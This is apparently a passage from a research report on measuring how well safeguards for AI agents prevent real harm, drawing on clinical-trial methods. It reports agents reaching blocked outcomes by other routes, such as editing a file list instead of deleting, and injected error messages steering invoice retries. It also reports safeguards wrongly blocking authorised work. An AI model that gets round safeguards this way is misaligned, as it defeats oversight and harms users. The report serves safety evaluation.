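The early stages are still worth measuring. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for usually judging safety by outcomes and rarely measuring attempted violations. If a safeguard stops every dangerous action this month, the outcome is perfect whether the agent attempted two or two hundred. But a company whose agent attempted two hundred has much more to lose if the safeguard fails.

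### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and increased deaths

A surrogate notoriously misled doctors who treated irregular heartbeats. People with irregular beats in the heart's lower chambers have almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac complications, so suppressing those beats after a heart attack seemed likely to save lives. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them effectively. According to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996), US regulators approved the drugs for severe cases before any trial had checked their effect on deaths. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

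The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in patients who had survived a heart attack. The investigators randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

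Arrhythmia itself killed 43 patients on the two drugs and 16 on placebo, according to the abstract of the trial's final report on them, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991). The investigators had stopped both drugs early because of the excess deaths, and they could not explain how the drugs caused them. Later results also showed a higher risk of death with moricizine.

Fleming and DeMets conclude that a measure correlated with an outcome is a valid surrogate only if the treatment's effect on the measure reliably predicts the treatment's overall effect on the outcome. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, cholesterol fell by an average of 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, so overall mortality rose by about 1 per cent.

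Some treatments improve both the surrogate and the outcome it stands for. A later Scandinavian trial of simvastatin found that the drug cut cholesterol by 25 per cent and deaths by 30 per cent. Results for one treatment or group of patients may not hold for another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the arrhythmia trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. The arrhythmia trial is good evidence that a plausible surrogate can fail, but it doesn't show that blocked commands are a bad surrogate for harm prevented.

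### How blocking can rise without harm falling

Fleming and DeMets list several reasons why surrogates fail, most of which have a counterpart in safeguards. A surrogate may lie outside the path that leads to the harm, or the treatment may block only one of several paths. The treatment may also do damage unrelated to the disease.

An agent that meets an obstacle can try another method. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, for example, agents edited the list of stored files instead of using a deletion command. If a company responded by blocking more deletion commands, its count of blocked actions could rise while agents kept removing files by other means.

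An agent can also do useful work after a block. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a safeguard called AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs with the safeguard on and 17 of 70 with it off, so blocked agents mostly did not cause the same harm another way. But AttriGuard also blocked nine authorised actions, and in all nine runs the user never got the authorised result. A plain count of 22 blocks would not have separated these nine runs from the 12 in which the agent completed the authorised task.

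A user can still cause the same harm by running the blocked command by hand, although the block may have helped if it made the user read the command first.

Other blocks prevent very little harm because the action could have been undone. A classifier that stops an agent from overwriting a file that has 30 saved versions saves the user about a minute of restoring the file.

A false block can itself cause damage, particularly halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's payment system to a new server. It switches off the old server, and the classifier then blocks the command that starts the new one. The shop can't take payments until somebody notices, however reasonable or suspicious each command looks by itself.

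Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions each month. Of these, 80 take half an hour each to reverse, and the other 20 are irreversible and take 20 hours each to deal with. The company installs a classifier that blocks 80 of the 100.

| Running total | Hours lost per month |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 440 |
| The classifier blocks 70 recoverable and 10 irreversible actions | 205 |
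| Agents achieve 3 of the blocked irreversible actions by another route | 265 |
| Users run 2 more of them by hand | 305 |
| The classifier also blocks 240 harmless actions, at half an hour each | 425 |

The classifier blocks 80 per cent of dangerous actions but reduces the hours lost by only 3 per cent. If it had instead blocked 62 recoverable and 18 irreversible actions, with everything else the same, it would still have blocked 80 per cent but would have reduced the hours lost by 39 per cent.

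Block rates are still useful to engineers developing a classifier, because they are quick to measure and respond directly to changes in it. Fleming and DeMets likewise accept surrogates in early trials that help researchers decide whether a treatment deserves a larger trial. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) encourages researchers whose trials rely on a surrogate to collect the outcome of real interest as a secondary measure. This can reveal harms and help later researchers check whether the surrogate predicts that outcome. Safeguard trials could likewise report hours or data lost alongside the miss rate.

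### Counting proposals and effects separately

In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) tested agents in a situation where the effect of an action can easily differ from what the agent proposed. An agent asks a service to send an invoice, and the request times out. The service may have done nothing, sent the invoice and lost the reply, or still be working on the request. Retrying is necessary if the service did nothing, but otherwise it could send a second invoice. An attacker may also have altered the error message to recommend a different address.

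Retinraj simulated this problem with invoices, support tickets and payments. He compared each agent's proposals with a ledger of everything the service had carried out, using these definitions:

- An unauthorised proposal is a request that changes what the user authorised, such as the invoice's address, or that reverses an earlier action without permission. It counts even if a safeguard denies it.
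- A changed-key proposal gives the request a new operation key, the label by which a service recognises a repeat. With a new key, the service may treat a retry as a separate order.
- An unauthorised effect is something the service did that the user had not authorised.
- A duplicate effect occurs when the service carries out an authorised request more than once, even if it later reverses the extra one.
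- Valid completion means that the service carried out the authorised request exactly once, with no unauthorised effects.

Checking only whether the user got the right result can miss harm. Retinraj rescored 12 older runs against the ledger and found only eight valid. Ten had originally passed because the correct invoice existed at the end, but in two of those, the service had sent that invoice before the timeout and the agent then sent another to an unauthorised recipient.

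Counting blocked actions can also mislead. In six runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna repeated a request after learning that the service was still working on it. Safeguards blocked five of the repeats, and the service ignored the sixth as a duplicate. The five blocks prevented no duplicate invoices, because those repeats also used the original request's key and the service would have ignored them too. Retinraj then replayed the same six requests, without those safeguards, against a simulated service that did not reserve keys for unfinished requests, and all six produced duplicates. The same five blocks could therefore prevent five duplicate invoices or none, depending on whether the service reserves those keys.

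This test might score 2 for primary outcome on the adapted scale. It measures effects as well as decisions, but the service is simulated, so nobody loses money if it sends an invoice twice.

### Runs in which nothing dangerous happens

A safeguard can have an excellent record because it had almost nothing to prevent, as happened with auto mode in Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection tests. If agents do no harm without the safeguard, a trial cannot show that it prevents harm.

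Retinraj first attacked three OpenAI models with only the simulated service's own protections in place, and planned to test safeguards only with models that caused harm. No model made an unauthorised or changed-key proposal in 324 attacked runs, so he ran no further comparison and does not claim that the safeguards succeeded. Three Claude models also made none in another 324 attacked runs.

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 144 runs with a safeguard that checks each retry against the user's request and the status of the original attempt, and all 144 were valid. A vendor could truthfully advertise that record, but the model also completed all 144 runs without the safeguard, so the record doesn't show that the safeguard prevented any harm.

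The zeros don't prove that the models would resist other attacks. Retinraj wrote the attacks himself, many runs shared a template, and the agents in these experiments had instructions for recovering from a timeout. A researcher who wants to know whether a safeguard can work needs a positive control, which is an agent or script that reliably misbehaves. Retinraj ran scripted attacks of this kind and, without a safeguard, 42 of 72 runs had unauthorised effects and 12 had duplicates. This confirms that his scoring can detect harm, but not that a real agent would ever behave like the script.

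A company with a more pragmatic question might be satisfied to learn that its agents cause no measurable harm with or without the safeguard. It could then reasonably decide that the safeguard isn't worth using for that work, at least until it changes the agent or the task. But it could not conclude that the safeguard would fail against a more dangerous agent.

### Lost work and delay

An agent can avoid doing harm by doing nothing, so a trial also has to measure unfinished work. Retinraj originally asked the models for "exactly one" invoice, and they apparently often took this to mean one attempt. When the first request had failed, they completed the task in 39 of 576 runs. After he explained the phrase and added a recovery procedure, they completed it in all 576. The models caused no unauthorised or duplicate effects with either set of instructions, so both sets would have scored the same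 on harm alone.

Delay alone can be a misleading measure. The median run for GPT-6.1 Sol took 4.35 seconds with the original instructions and 5.70 seconds with the clearer ones, because the agent finished tasks it had previously abandoned. A safeguard that makes agents give up early can therefore appear to save time. Researchers should measure the time until the task is complete, including any time the user spends finishing it by hand.

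Attackers can also cause harm by stopping useful work. In a repeat of the experiment with the original instructions, GPT-6 Luna completed 9 of 72 tasks after a neutral error message but only 1 of 72 after a malicious one. Retinraj treats this difference cautiously because the tasks resemble one another. If the difference is real, the attack left invoices unsent without causing any dangerous action that a classifier could block.

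*AgentGuard* (2026) includes the loss of harmless work in its outcome categories. Three reviewers compared 300 runs by a coding agent with learned safety rules with the same agent's behaviour without the rules. They recorded a safety gain if the rules prevented an abnormal action, and a safety loss if the rules introduced one. A separate category covered safety gains that came with the loss of some harmless work. In 55 runs (18 per cent), the agent failed to do harmless work that it could have completed.

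This comparison comes closer to measuring harm prevented than a block count does, because it includes what the agent did without the rules. But agents vary from run to run. If an agent deletes a folder in a run without the rules but not in a run with them, the rules may have prevented the deletion, or the agent may have chosen differently. Repeating each task many times with and without the rules would help distinguish these explanations.

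### Who decides what counts as harm

The AgentGuard reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81, but they could still be wrong about what matters to users. A panel of engineers may rate a deleted test file as trivial without knowing that the user spent two weeks making it. Using an expert panel also lowers the primary outcome score, as in the Bell's palsy trial.

Users are better placed to recognise their own losses. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used objections people made in real coding sessions to identify the agent's consequential decisions for one part of a benchmark. In their example, an agent cleaning up after a session risks deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. Human reviewers still had to confirm that each objection concerned a consequential decision, and they reached final agreement on 93 of 100 sessions.

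User objections are an incomplete measure of harm, because users can object only to what they notice and may not mind damage to someone else. For example, an agent might cancel a colleague's computing job to free capacity, so the user gets a faster result while the colleague loses a night's work. A pragmatic trial should therefore ask the owner of the affected file, job or account whether there was a loss. Experts could then judge whether the agent caused it, since the owner may not be able to tell.

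A model can grade far more sessions than people can, as Anthropic's model did using a severity scale from 0 to 10. But like the panel, the model has no information about what the files were worth, and it can use only what the session contains. Researchers could estimate how often its grades are wrong by asking the affected people about a random sample of graded sessions, including some the model graded as harmless.

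Combining different harms into one count can also hide an increase in the most serious ones. In medicine, a composite outcome counts patients who have at least one of several events, and Loudon and colleagues give a trial a lower score if some of those events matter much less than others. Suppose a safeguard trial counts "any unauthorised change". The control group has 98 stray files and 2 destroyed databases, and the safeguard group has 46 stray files and 4 destroyed databases. The composite falls from 100 to 50, although the number of destroyed databases doubles. With so few databases, the increase could be due to chance, but the composite would hide a real increase too.

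In the arrhythmia trial, non-fatal events such as fainting and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so adding them to the deaths would have made the drugs look less dangerous. Safeguard researchers should therefore report each kind of harm separately. They can also convert harms into hours or money and add those up, though people will disagree about how much to count for a leaked medical record.

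### Harm that appears after the session ends

Some harm is not yet visible when the agent reports that it has finished. In Retinraj's simulations, a request could still be pending when the agent stopped, so he let the service settle it before scoring the run. Other harms take much longer to surface. A company may not discover that an agent deleted its backups until a disk fails months later. It may not find a duplicate payment until it reconciles its accounts at the end of the quarter, or learn that an agent exposed a password until somebody uses it.

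Loudon and colleagues lower the primary outcome score when researchers measure an important outcome earlier than usual care would. A long follow-up can still be pragmatic if it doesn't change how people behave. They give a follow-up score of 4 to a trial of a course for people with chronic pain, which used postal questionnaires after six and twelve months. They give a 1 to a trial of heart drugs around surgery, because it added three days of continuous heart monitoring, extra blood tests, and an unscheduled visit after a cardiac event.

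The equivalent of that extra visit would be a researcher who calls the user after every serious block. The call might produce a good account of the incident, but it would also remind the user to read the next prompt more carefully. The most pragmatic approach is to use records that exist anyway, as medical researchers use hospital admissions and deaths. The following equivalents for agents are new suggestions:

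- Requests to restore files from a backup can reveal deletions and overwrites.
- Refunds and reversed payments can reveal purchases or transfers that nobody wanted.
- Incident tickets can reveal outages, and often how long staff took to repair them.
- Cancelled passwords and access keys can reveal suspected leaks.

If researchers randomly assign who gets the safeguard, they can compare the total number of file restores in each group without tracing every one to an agent. But random variation in restores unrelated to agents may hide the safeguard's effect. Suppose each group would normally have 1,000 restores a month, 40 of them due to agents. A safeguard that halves the agents' share reduces the total by only 20, while chance alone makes a count of this size vary by about 30 from month to month. Giving agents their own accounts would help, because researchers could then count only the restores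 of files that an agent had changed.

Every session also needs the same length of follow-up. If researchers stop counting harm on the last day of a 90-day trial, they observe the first session's consequences for three months and the last session's for a few hours. They should instead follow each session for, say, 90 days after it ends, or longer if the company checks its accounts or backups less often than that.

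A safeguard can also change the records themselves. People may open tickets to complain about false blocks, so total tickets could rise even as outages fall. Someone who doesn't know which group each ticket came from should therefore sort them by cause. Counts of successful restores can also miss the loss of unrecoverable files. If an agent deletes a file and its backup, there may be no successful restore to count, so researchers also need to look for failed restores and for tickets about data that nobody could recover.

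## How can a pragmatic trial be run when a failure could be irreversible?

Restore requests, refunds and incident tickets measure harm only after somebody has suffered it. The most informative pragmatic trial would give one group of users a safeguard, give another group none, and count the databases and backups each group lost. Most companies would rightly refuse to take part, because some of the losses would fall on customers and colleagues who had not agreed to the trial.

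Nobody seems to have published a randomised field test of an agent safeguard in 2025 or 2026. One of the nearest studies, *Safety Nudges* (2026), is a field study of a browser extension that flags worrying behaviour in chatbots' replies but does not stop an agent's actions. Forty-five frequent users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said it made them more aware of possible harms, but their trust and behaviour changed in more varied ways.

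*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent safeguard that was tried only on test tasks. An assistant called Fo holds a doubtful message and asks the user before sending it. On tasks that tempted Fo to contact people unasked, 93 per cent of its runs were free of violations, compared with 91 per cent without the guardrails. On tasks that tempted it to reveal private details, the figures were 91 and 79 per cent. The guardrails only slightly reduced the share of legitimate messages that went through, from 93 to 91 per cent.

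### Comparing two working safeguards

A trial can give each group a different safeguard, so that nobody goes without one. *Effectiveness of Iodophor vs Chlorhexidine Solutions for Surgical Site Infections* describes the PREP-IT trials, which use this approach to compare two antiseptics in patients having a fracture repaired. A company could likewise give some teams a classifier and others confirmation prompts. The result would show which group suffered less harm, but not how much harm either safeguard prevented. If each group lost ten files, the safeguards might have prevented many more losses or none.

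A trial can still compare a safeguard with no safeguard if it enrolls people who already run agents with every check off. Anthropic says that users who have chosen their own default may see a one-time prompt asking whether they want to switch to auto mode. Anthropic could show that prompt to a random half of the users who bypass permissions and to the rest some months later, which would take no protection away from anyone. But many users would decline to switch, so the difference between the halves would be small and the trial would have to be large.

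### Running a classifier silently

In a silent trial, the new classifier classifies live actions alongside the current safeguard, but its outputs have no effect. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind on a medical model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On the original data, the model had a 90 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one. On live patients the figure was 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the model labelled every kidney obstructed. The doctors never saw these predictions, so the errors harmed no children.

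Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the figure to 85 per cent, and a retrained model reached 91 per cent on a second group of live patients.

An action classifier could fail just as abruptly if a company's tools formatted commands in an unfamiliar way. A silent trial would reveal that failure and measure miss and false-block rates on the company's own traffic, but it could not show what agents do after a block or whether users switch the classifier off. *TRIAGE* makes a similar distinction in medicine: silent running can detect drift in a model's performance, but only a test in which clinicians see the output can measure changed decisions and alert fatigue.

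Even in a silent trial, it would be wrong for researchers simply to log the new classifier's warning that an agent is about to erase a hospital's records. They can agree beforehand that the most serious warnings will stop the agent's action, and count any of these that prove correct as misses by the current safeguard. Medicine offers little settled guidance on such choices. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a review that found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials.

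### Planting harmless probes

Security teams already plant probes in real work by sending employees fake phishing emails. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months. Warnings above suspicious emails worked, and adding detailed reasons to them made no significant difference. But employees who were sent to a voluntary training page after falling for a fake email became more susceptible to later ones, perhaps because the exercise gave them a false sense of security. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran an eight-month randomised experiment with over 19,500 healthcare employees and also found that training had limited value.

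For agents, the equivalent is a fake dangerous command shown during real work. It would test whether people are more careful than Anthropic's paid testers when their own files seem to be at stake, but it would not measure harm. The phishing results also suggest that companies may fail to keep developers attentive with fake commands, since developers may come to assume that any alarming prompt is a drill.

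Probes also stop working if colleagues warn one another. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reduced this risk by dividing employees into 30 random groups, sending each person at most ten fake emails in a year, and never repeating a template to the same person.

### Randomising organisations or the order of a rollout

Where colleagues share settings and advice, researchers can randomise whole teams or organisations. In a parallel trial, half of them get the new safeguard while the rest keep the current one over the same period. The results then reflect the administrators' choices, but one unusually careless organisation can distort them if the trial includes only a few.

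In a stepped-wedge trial, every organisation eventually gets the new safeguard, in a random order. Software companies already release features in stages. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default for individual and team plans first and left enterprise and cloud customers for later. Because the order depended on the type of plan, a difference between early and late customers might come from the customers themselves rather than from auto mode. Randomising the order would remove that bias. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) defends randomisation for this reason, even when investigators find it inconvenient.

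A serious weakness of the design is that any other change over time can look like an effect of the treatment. This happens because, as Hemming and Taljaard (2020) point out in *Reflection on modern methods*, observations without the treatment come, on average, from earlier dates than observations with it. The invented figures below show harmful sessions per 100,000 in three groups of companies. Bold marks the months when the safeguard is in use. The safeguard has no effect, but a new model released at the start of month 3 halves the rate of harmful sessions.

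| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | **40** | **20** | **20** |
| Group B | 40 | 40 | **20** | **20** |
| Group C | 40 | 40 | 20 | **20** |

The average is 36.7 without the safeguard and 23.3 with it, so a useless safeguard appears to cut harm by 36 per cent. Comparing groups only within the same month removes this error. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls this a "vertical" analysis and notes that it preserves the randomisation. But it leaves fewer useful comparisons, and none in month 4. Hemming and Taljaard conclude that a parallel trial is usually better where one is feasible.

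### A worked trial of a confirmation step

Suppose several companies already use an action classifier and want to know whether people should also confirm irreversible actions that the classifier allows. In Anthropic's experiment, people acting as a second check would have stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but they were also approving routine prompts. In Anthropic's separate sample of tool calls, a model classed 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible. A developer whose agents take 200 actions a day might therefore see only one or two of the new prompts a day, few enough that they might read them. The protocol below and its scores were constructed for this report.

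The trial randomizes teams of about ten developers who share projects and settings. Within each company, it assigns half the teams to the classifier plus the confirmation step and half to the classifier alone, so no team has less protection than usual. Each confirmation prompt shows what the action would destroy or change. The trial runs for 12 weeks.

In both groups, the companies keep a hidden copy of every file that an agent deletes or overwrites, and return it when the owner reports a loss. Researchers can then count the deletions that would have been permanent, while the files remain recoverable. Copies can't undo a payment or a password leak, so the trial excludes agents that can move money or publish data.

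The primary outcome is a session in which the agent does unauthorised damage that would have taken the owner at least an hour to repair. Researchers check restore requests and incident tickets for such damage for 90 days after each session, and ask owners about it once the 12 weeks are over. They also record unfinished tasks and time spent on prompts.

An independent committee follows a stopping rule that the researchers fix in advance. It compares the groups when 20 teams have had a harmful session:

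- If 15 or more of those teams have the confirmation step, the committee stops the trial, because the step may be doing harm, perhaps by making people careless elsewhere.
- If 18 or more are in the comparison group, the committee ends the trial early and recommends the step for everyone.

If the step made no difference, chance would trigger the first rule about 2 per cent of the time and the second about 0.02 per cent of the time. The committee needs less evidence to stop for harm because continuing could hurt people, while a false alarm would only waste the trial. A single disaster, such as the loss of a live database, would pause the agents involved while the committee investigated, but it couldn't show which group was safer.

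The main analysis is by intention to treat, so it includes teams that ignored or disabled the step. Researchers calculate each team's share of harmful sessions and compare the average shares in the two groups.

| Domain | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 4 | All teams and tasks count, except agents that can move money or publish data |
| Recruitment | 4 | Companies volunteer, but sessions enter through ordinary work |
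| Setting | 5 | Agents work on the companies' own projects |
| Organisation | 4 | Existing staff run the safeguards, but companies store extra copies of files |
| Flexibility (delivery) | 3 | Companies keep their own classifier settings, but the protocol fixes the prompt |
| Flexibility (adherence) | 5 | Users can approve without reading, or change mode |
| Follow-up | 4 | Researchers rely on ordinary records and question owners only at the end |
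| Primary outcome | 4 | Owners judge damage to real work, but the hidden copies make some of the loss hypothetical |
| Primary analysis | 5 | Every team counts in its assigned group |

The PREP-IT investigators also published a reason for every score. For example, they gave their trials a 4 for setting because most of the hospitals were regional referral centres. The reasons matter more than the scores, since another rater could easily score the trials differently. In *Use of PRECIS ratings in the National Institutes of Health*, raters who scored five trials reached intraclass correlations of only 0.05 to 0.31, despite training and detailed information.

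### How many sessions the trial needs

The protocol counts damage of an hour or more because a trial limited to disasters would have to be enormous. For 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference) at the 5 per cent significance level, the standard approximation is:

sessions per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful sessions in the two groups. With the rates of 6.3 and 2.4 per cent that Anthropic found in flagged sessions, the formula gives about 425 sessions per group. Kelly and colleagues recommend a 0.5 per cent significance level for new claims about AI, which would raise the number to about 720.

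Those percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If one session in a thousand is flagged, researchers need about 425,000 sessions per group to find 425 flagged ones. They would expect about 27 seriously harmful sessions in one group and 10 in the other. Counting harm across all sessions avoids any bias in the flagging but requires slightly more sessions, about 450,000 per group.

The confirmation step would need an even larger trial, because the classifier has already removed some of the harm. Detecting a drop from 2.4 to 1.2 per 100,000 sessions would take about 2 million sessions per group. Smaller losses are presumably more common. If 40 sessions in 100,000 caused an hour's damage and the step halved that, about 118,000 sessions per group would be enough. Both rates are assumptions, and the companies would need to check the first against their own records before starting.

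Clustering adds to this total because sessions within a team resemble one another. If each developer runs 20 sessions a week, a team of ten contributes 2,400 in 12 weeks, so 118,000 sessions would take about 49 teams per group if the sessions were independent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.0003, the design effect is 1 + 2,399 × 0.0003, or about 1.7, which raises the requirement to about 85 teams per group, or 1,700 developers in total.

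That correlation is also an assumption, though rare outcomes tend to have very small correlations. If it were 0.02, the figure used earlier for 550 colleagues, the trial would need about 2,400 teams per group. A correlation that high would mean a few teams caused nearly all the harm. This is unlikely but possible, so researchers should first estimate the correlation from past incidents.

The sample size calculation for a stepped-wedge version must account for time and repeated measurement as well as clustering. Martin, Taljaard and colleagues (2016) found in *Systematic review finds major deficiencies in sample size methodology and reporting* that many published stepped-wedge trials had not handled this properly.

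### Updates and switching

A new model released during a parallel trial reaches both groups on the same day, so the comparison stays fair. But if the new model rarely attempts dangerous deletions, the step may prevent losses in the first six weeks and almost none in the last six, which an overall average would not show.

Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, but over 12 weeks that would leave developers with an outdated agent, and some would switch to another. The worked trial therefore allows ordinary updates and reports results separately for each version. If a vendor adds its own confirmation step during the trial, the comparison group is then receiving the treatment too, so the main analysis should use only data from before that date. The researchers need to write this rule down before they see any results. They can also rescore the trial with PRECIS-2 after a major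 change. *Pragmatic Elements*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a nursing home trial whose team used PRECIS-2 to track how adaptations made the trial more pragmatic or more explanatory.

Users can weaken the comparison too. A developer might copy the confirmation rule from a colleague in another team, or do risky work with a different agent. If everyone stays in the group to which chance assigned them, switching shrinks the measured effect:

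measured difference = true difference × (1 − share of comparison sessions with the step − share of treatment sessions without it)

If those shares are 10 and 15 per cent, the measured difference is three quarters of the true one, and the trial needs about 150 teams per group instead of 85. Randomising whole companies would prevent most copying but leave far fewer units to randomise. People could still use other agents, so companies should count damage from any agent, not just the one under test.

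### Consent and control of the data

People may change their behaviour if they know exactly what researchers are measuring, but they still have a right to know they are in a study. Hemming and Taljaard write that researchers running cluster trials often get permission from a "gatekeeper", such as the manager of a medical practice, and that an ethics committee can sometimes waive individual consent. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials* names the Ottawa Statement as the benchmark for deciding who must consent.

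An employer's permission is a weak substitute for a developer's own, because the employer could use the results against the developer. The worked trial needs little secrecy. Companies can tell everyone that they are comparing two safety configurations and will study records of damaged work. They can also let people keep their data out and promise that managers won't see individual results. They would withhold only the existence of the hidden copies, since people who knew about them might take more risks. Fake commands involve more deception. Kelly and colleagues require ethics board approval for any deception and a debriefing afterwards.

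Vendors are another obstacle because they hold the session logs and have a commercial interest in the result. Lain and colleagues similarly depended on their partner company, which designed the fake emails, ran the systems that sent them, and gave the researchers anonymised data at the end. An outside group can reduce this dependence by assigning the teams itself and registering the analysis in advance. In the worked trial, the most important records (restore requests, tickets and the hidden copies) belong to the customers. If the customers can also count sessions themselves, the vendor would have to supply little more than the dates of its updates.

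### When an explanatory test should come first

When a pragmatic trial fails, researchers often can't tell why. *The use of a risk assessment and decision support tool (CRISP)*, the protocol for a trial of a cancer-screening tool in general practice, notes that many earlier trials in primary care skipped testing under ideal conditions and then failed for unclear reasons. The CRISP investigators therefore tested their tool under ideal conditions first, reasoning that if it failed there, it would not work in practice.

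That reasoning holds only if the first test favours the treatment. Anthropic's paid testers had no files to lose, so their 13.6 per cent result is not the best human review can do. A fair explanatory test of the confirmation step would use rested developers, few prompts, clear descriptions and realistic commands, including some dangerous ones. If people still approved most of the dangerous commands, a trial with 1,700 developers would be a waste of time.

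A promising step is not ready for a pragmatic trial if it often interrupts harmless work or causes failures halfway through a task, or if its designers are still rewriting it every week. Silent running could catch some of these problems, as it did for the kidney model, by showing how often the step would have appeared and for which actions. The companies should also practise restoring files from the hidden copies, since the trial's safety depends on them.

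The argument for waiting is weaker when a vendor is going to release the safeguard anyway. In medicine, *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers cannot justify delaying a treatment for some people mainly to measure it if they already know it works. But where a staged rollout is inevitable, it says, randomising the order gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations. A vendor that has to release a safeguard in stages can randomise the order with little extra effort, even if the earlier tests were incomplete.

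## Which dimensions decide whether a result carries over to deployment?

Few companies will run a trial with 1,700 developers, so most will have to read someone else's test of a safeguard and judge which of its differences from their own deployment matter. A low PRECIS-2 score indicates that a difference exists but does not measure how much it changes the result.

### When a difference matters

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions got longer, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. A company whose developers work in longer sessions than the testers did should therefore expect human reviewers to block a smaller share than the experiment suggests, but it has no reason to expect session length to lower the classifier's block rate.

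Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* that a treatment's average effect may differ between a clinical trial and the population of interest if an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes how well the treatment works, is more or less common in that population than in the trial. The characteristic must both change the effect and differ in frequency between the two groups. For example, the ambiguity of users' requests changes how much a classifier misses, but a company can ignore it if its requests are exactly as ambiguous as those in the test.

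Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can carry a result from one population to another. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If age changes the effect, but people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can reweight the Los Angeles results:

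P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if everyone there received treatment x. On the right, z is an age group. The trial gives the probability of the outcome in each group under treatment, and P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that group. The sum runs over all the groups. The case-mix formula for miss rates is the same calculation.

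The formula can fail if researchers record the wrong characteristic. Suppose they record people's language skills but not their ages, and skill increases with age but doesn't affect the outcome. If New Yorkers are no older but learn languages sooner, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, whereas if they have better skills because they are older, the result needs adjusting. The data on language skills could look identical in both cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ.

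A test result may also fail to carry over to a company whose developers have more experience than the people in the test. Experience doesn't itself change a classifier's verdict on a command, but experienced developers might write shorter and more ambiguous requests, and the classifier would then probably miss more commands that it should flag. The company might find out whether its developers write this way by reading a sample of their requests, but not by counting their years of experience.

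Pearl and Bareinboim also prove that researchers can ignore differences in who tends to receive a treatment, because randomisation removes their influence. Adherence still matters, because the proof concerns the effect of receiving the treatment, and a vendor that makes a classifier the default only assigns it. If users in deployment switch the classifier off more often than those in the trial, the default will prevent less harm, even if the classifier works equally well for everyone who keeps it.

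Reweighting also needs some overlap between the test and the deployment. If a test contains only file deletions, its results can't be reweighted to estimate how well a safeguard handles bank transfers. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, recommends that researchers check for overlap before they calculate anything.

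These rules are deliberately cautious. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that any variable might change the effect, so a result may carry over even when their method can't guarantee it.

### A model with four factors

For an action classifier, a simple model shows how differences between test and deployment combine:

share of harm prevented = share of dangerous actions inspected × share occurring while the safeguard is on × share detected × share of blocks that hold

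A block holds if neither the agent nor the user then causes the same harm another way. The following values are illustrative because they come from different studies and the last is an assumption.

- Inspected: 0.63. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the AmPermBench study, reports that 160 of the agent's 253 actions reached the classifier. The dangerous actions alone give nearly the same figure, 91 of 142.
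- On: 0.75. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed in June 2026.
- Detected: 0.83. The classifier missed 17 per cent of Anthropic's 52 real overreaching actions.
- Held: 0.9. Nobody seems to have measured this in live use.

The product is 0.63 × 0.75 × 0.83 × 0.9, or about 35 per cent. A reader who saw only the 83 per cent detection rate would expect more than twice as much protection. The table shows where the difference comes from. It assumes the 83 per cent comes from a test in which the classifier inspects every action, stays on, and every block holds.

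| Factor | Test | Deployment | Test ÷ deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| On | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Detected | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Held | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Share of harm prevented | 0.83 | 0.35 | 2.35 |

Because the factors multiply, the one that changes by the largest ratio between the test and deployment distorts the result most. A low value doesn't by itself make the prediction inaccurate. If the classifier detected only half of the dangerous actions in both settings, the detection rate measured in the test would be discouraging, but it would still match the rate in deployment.

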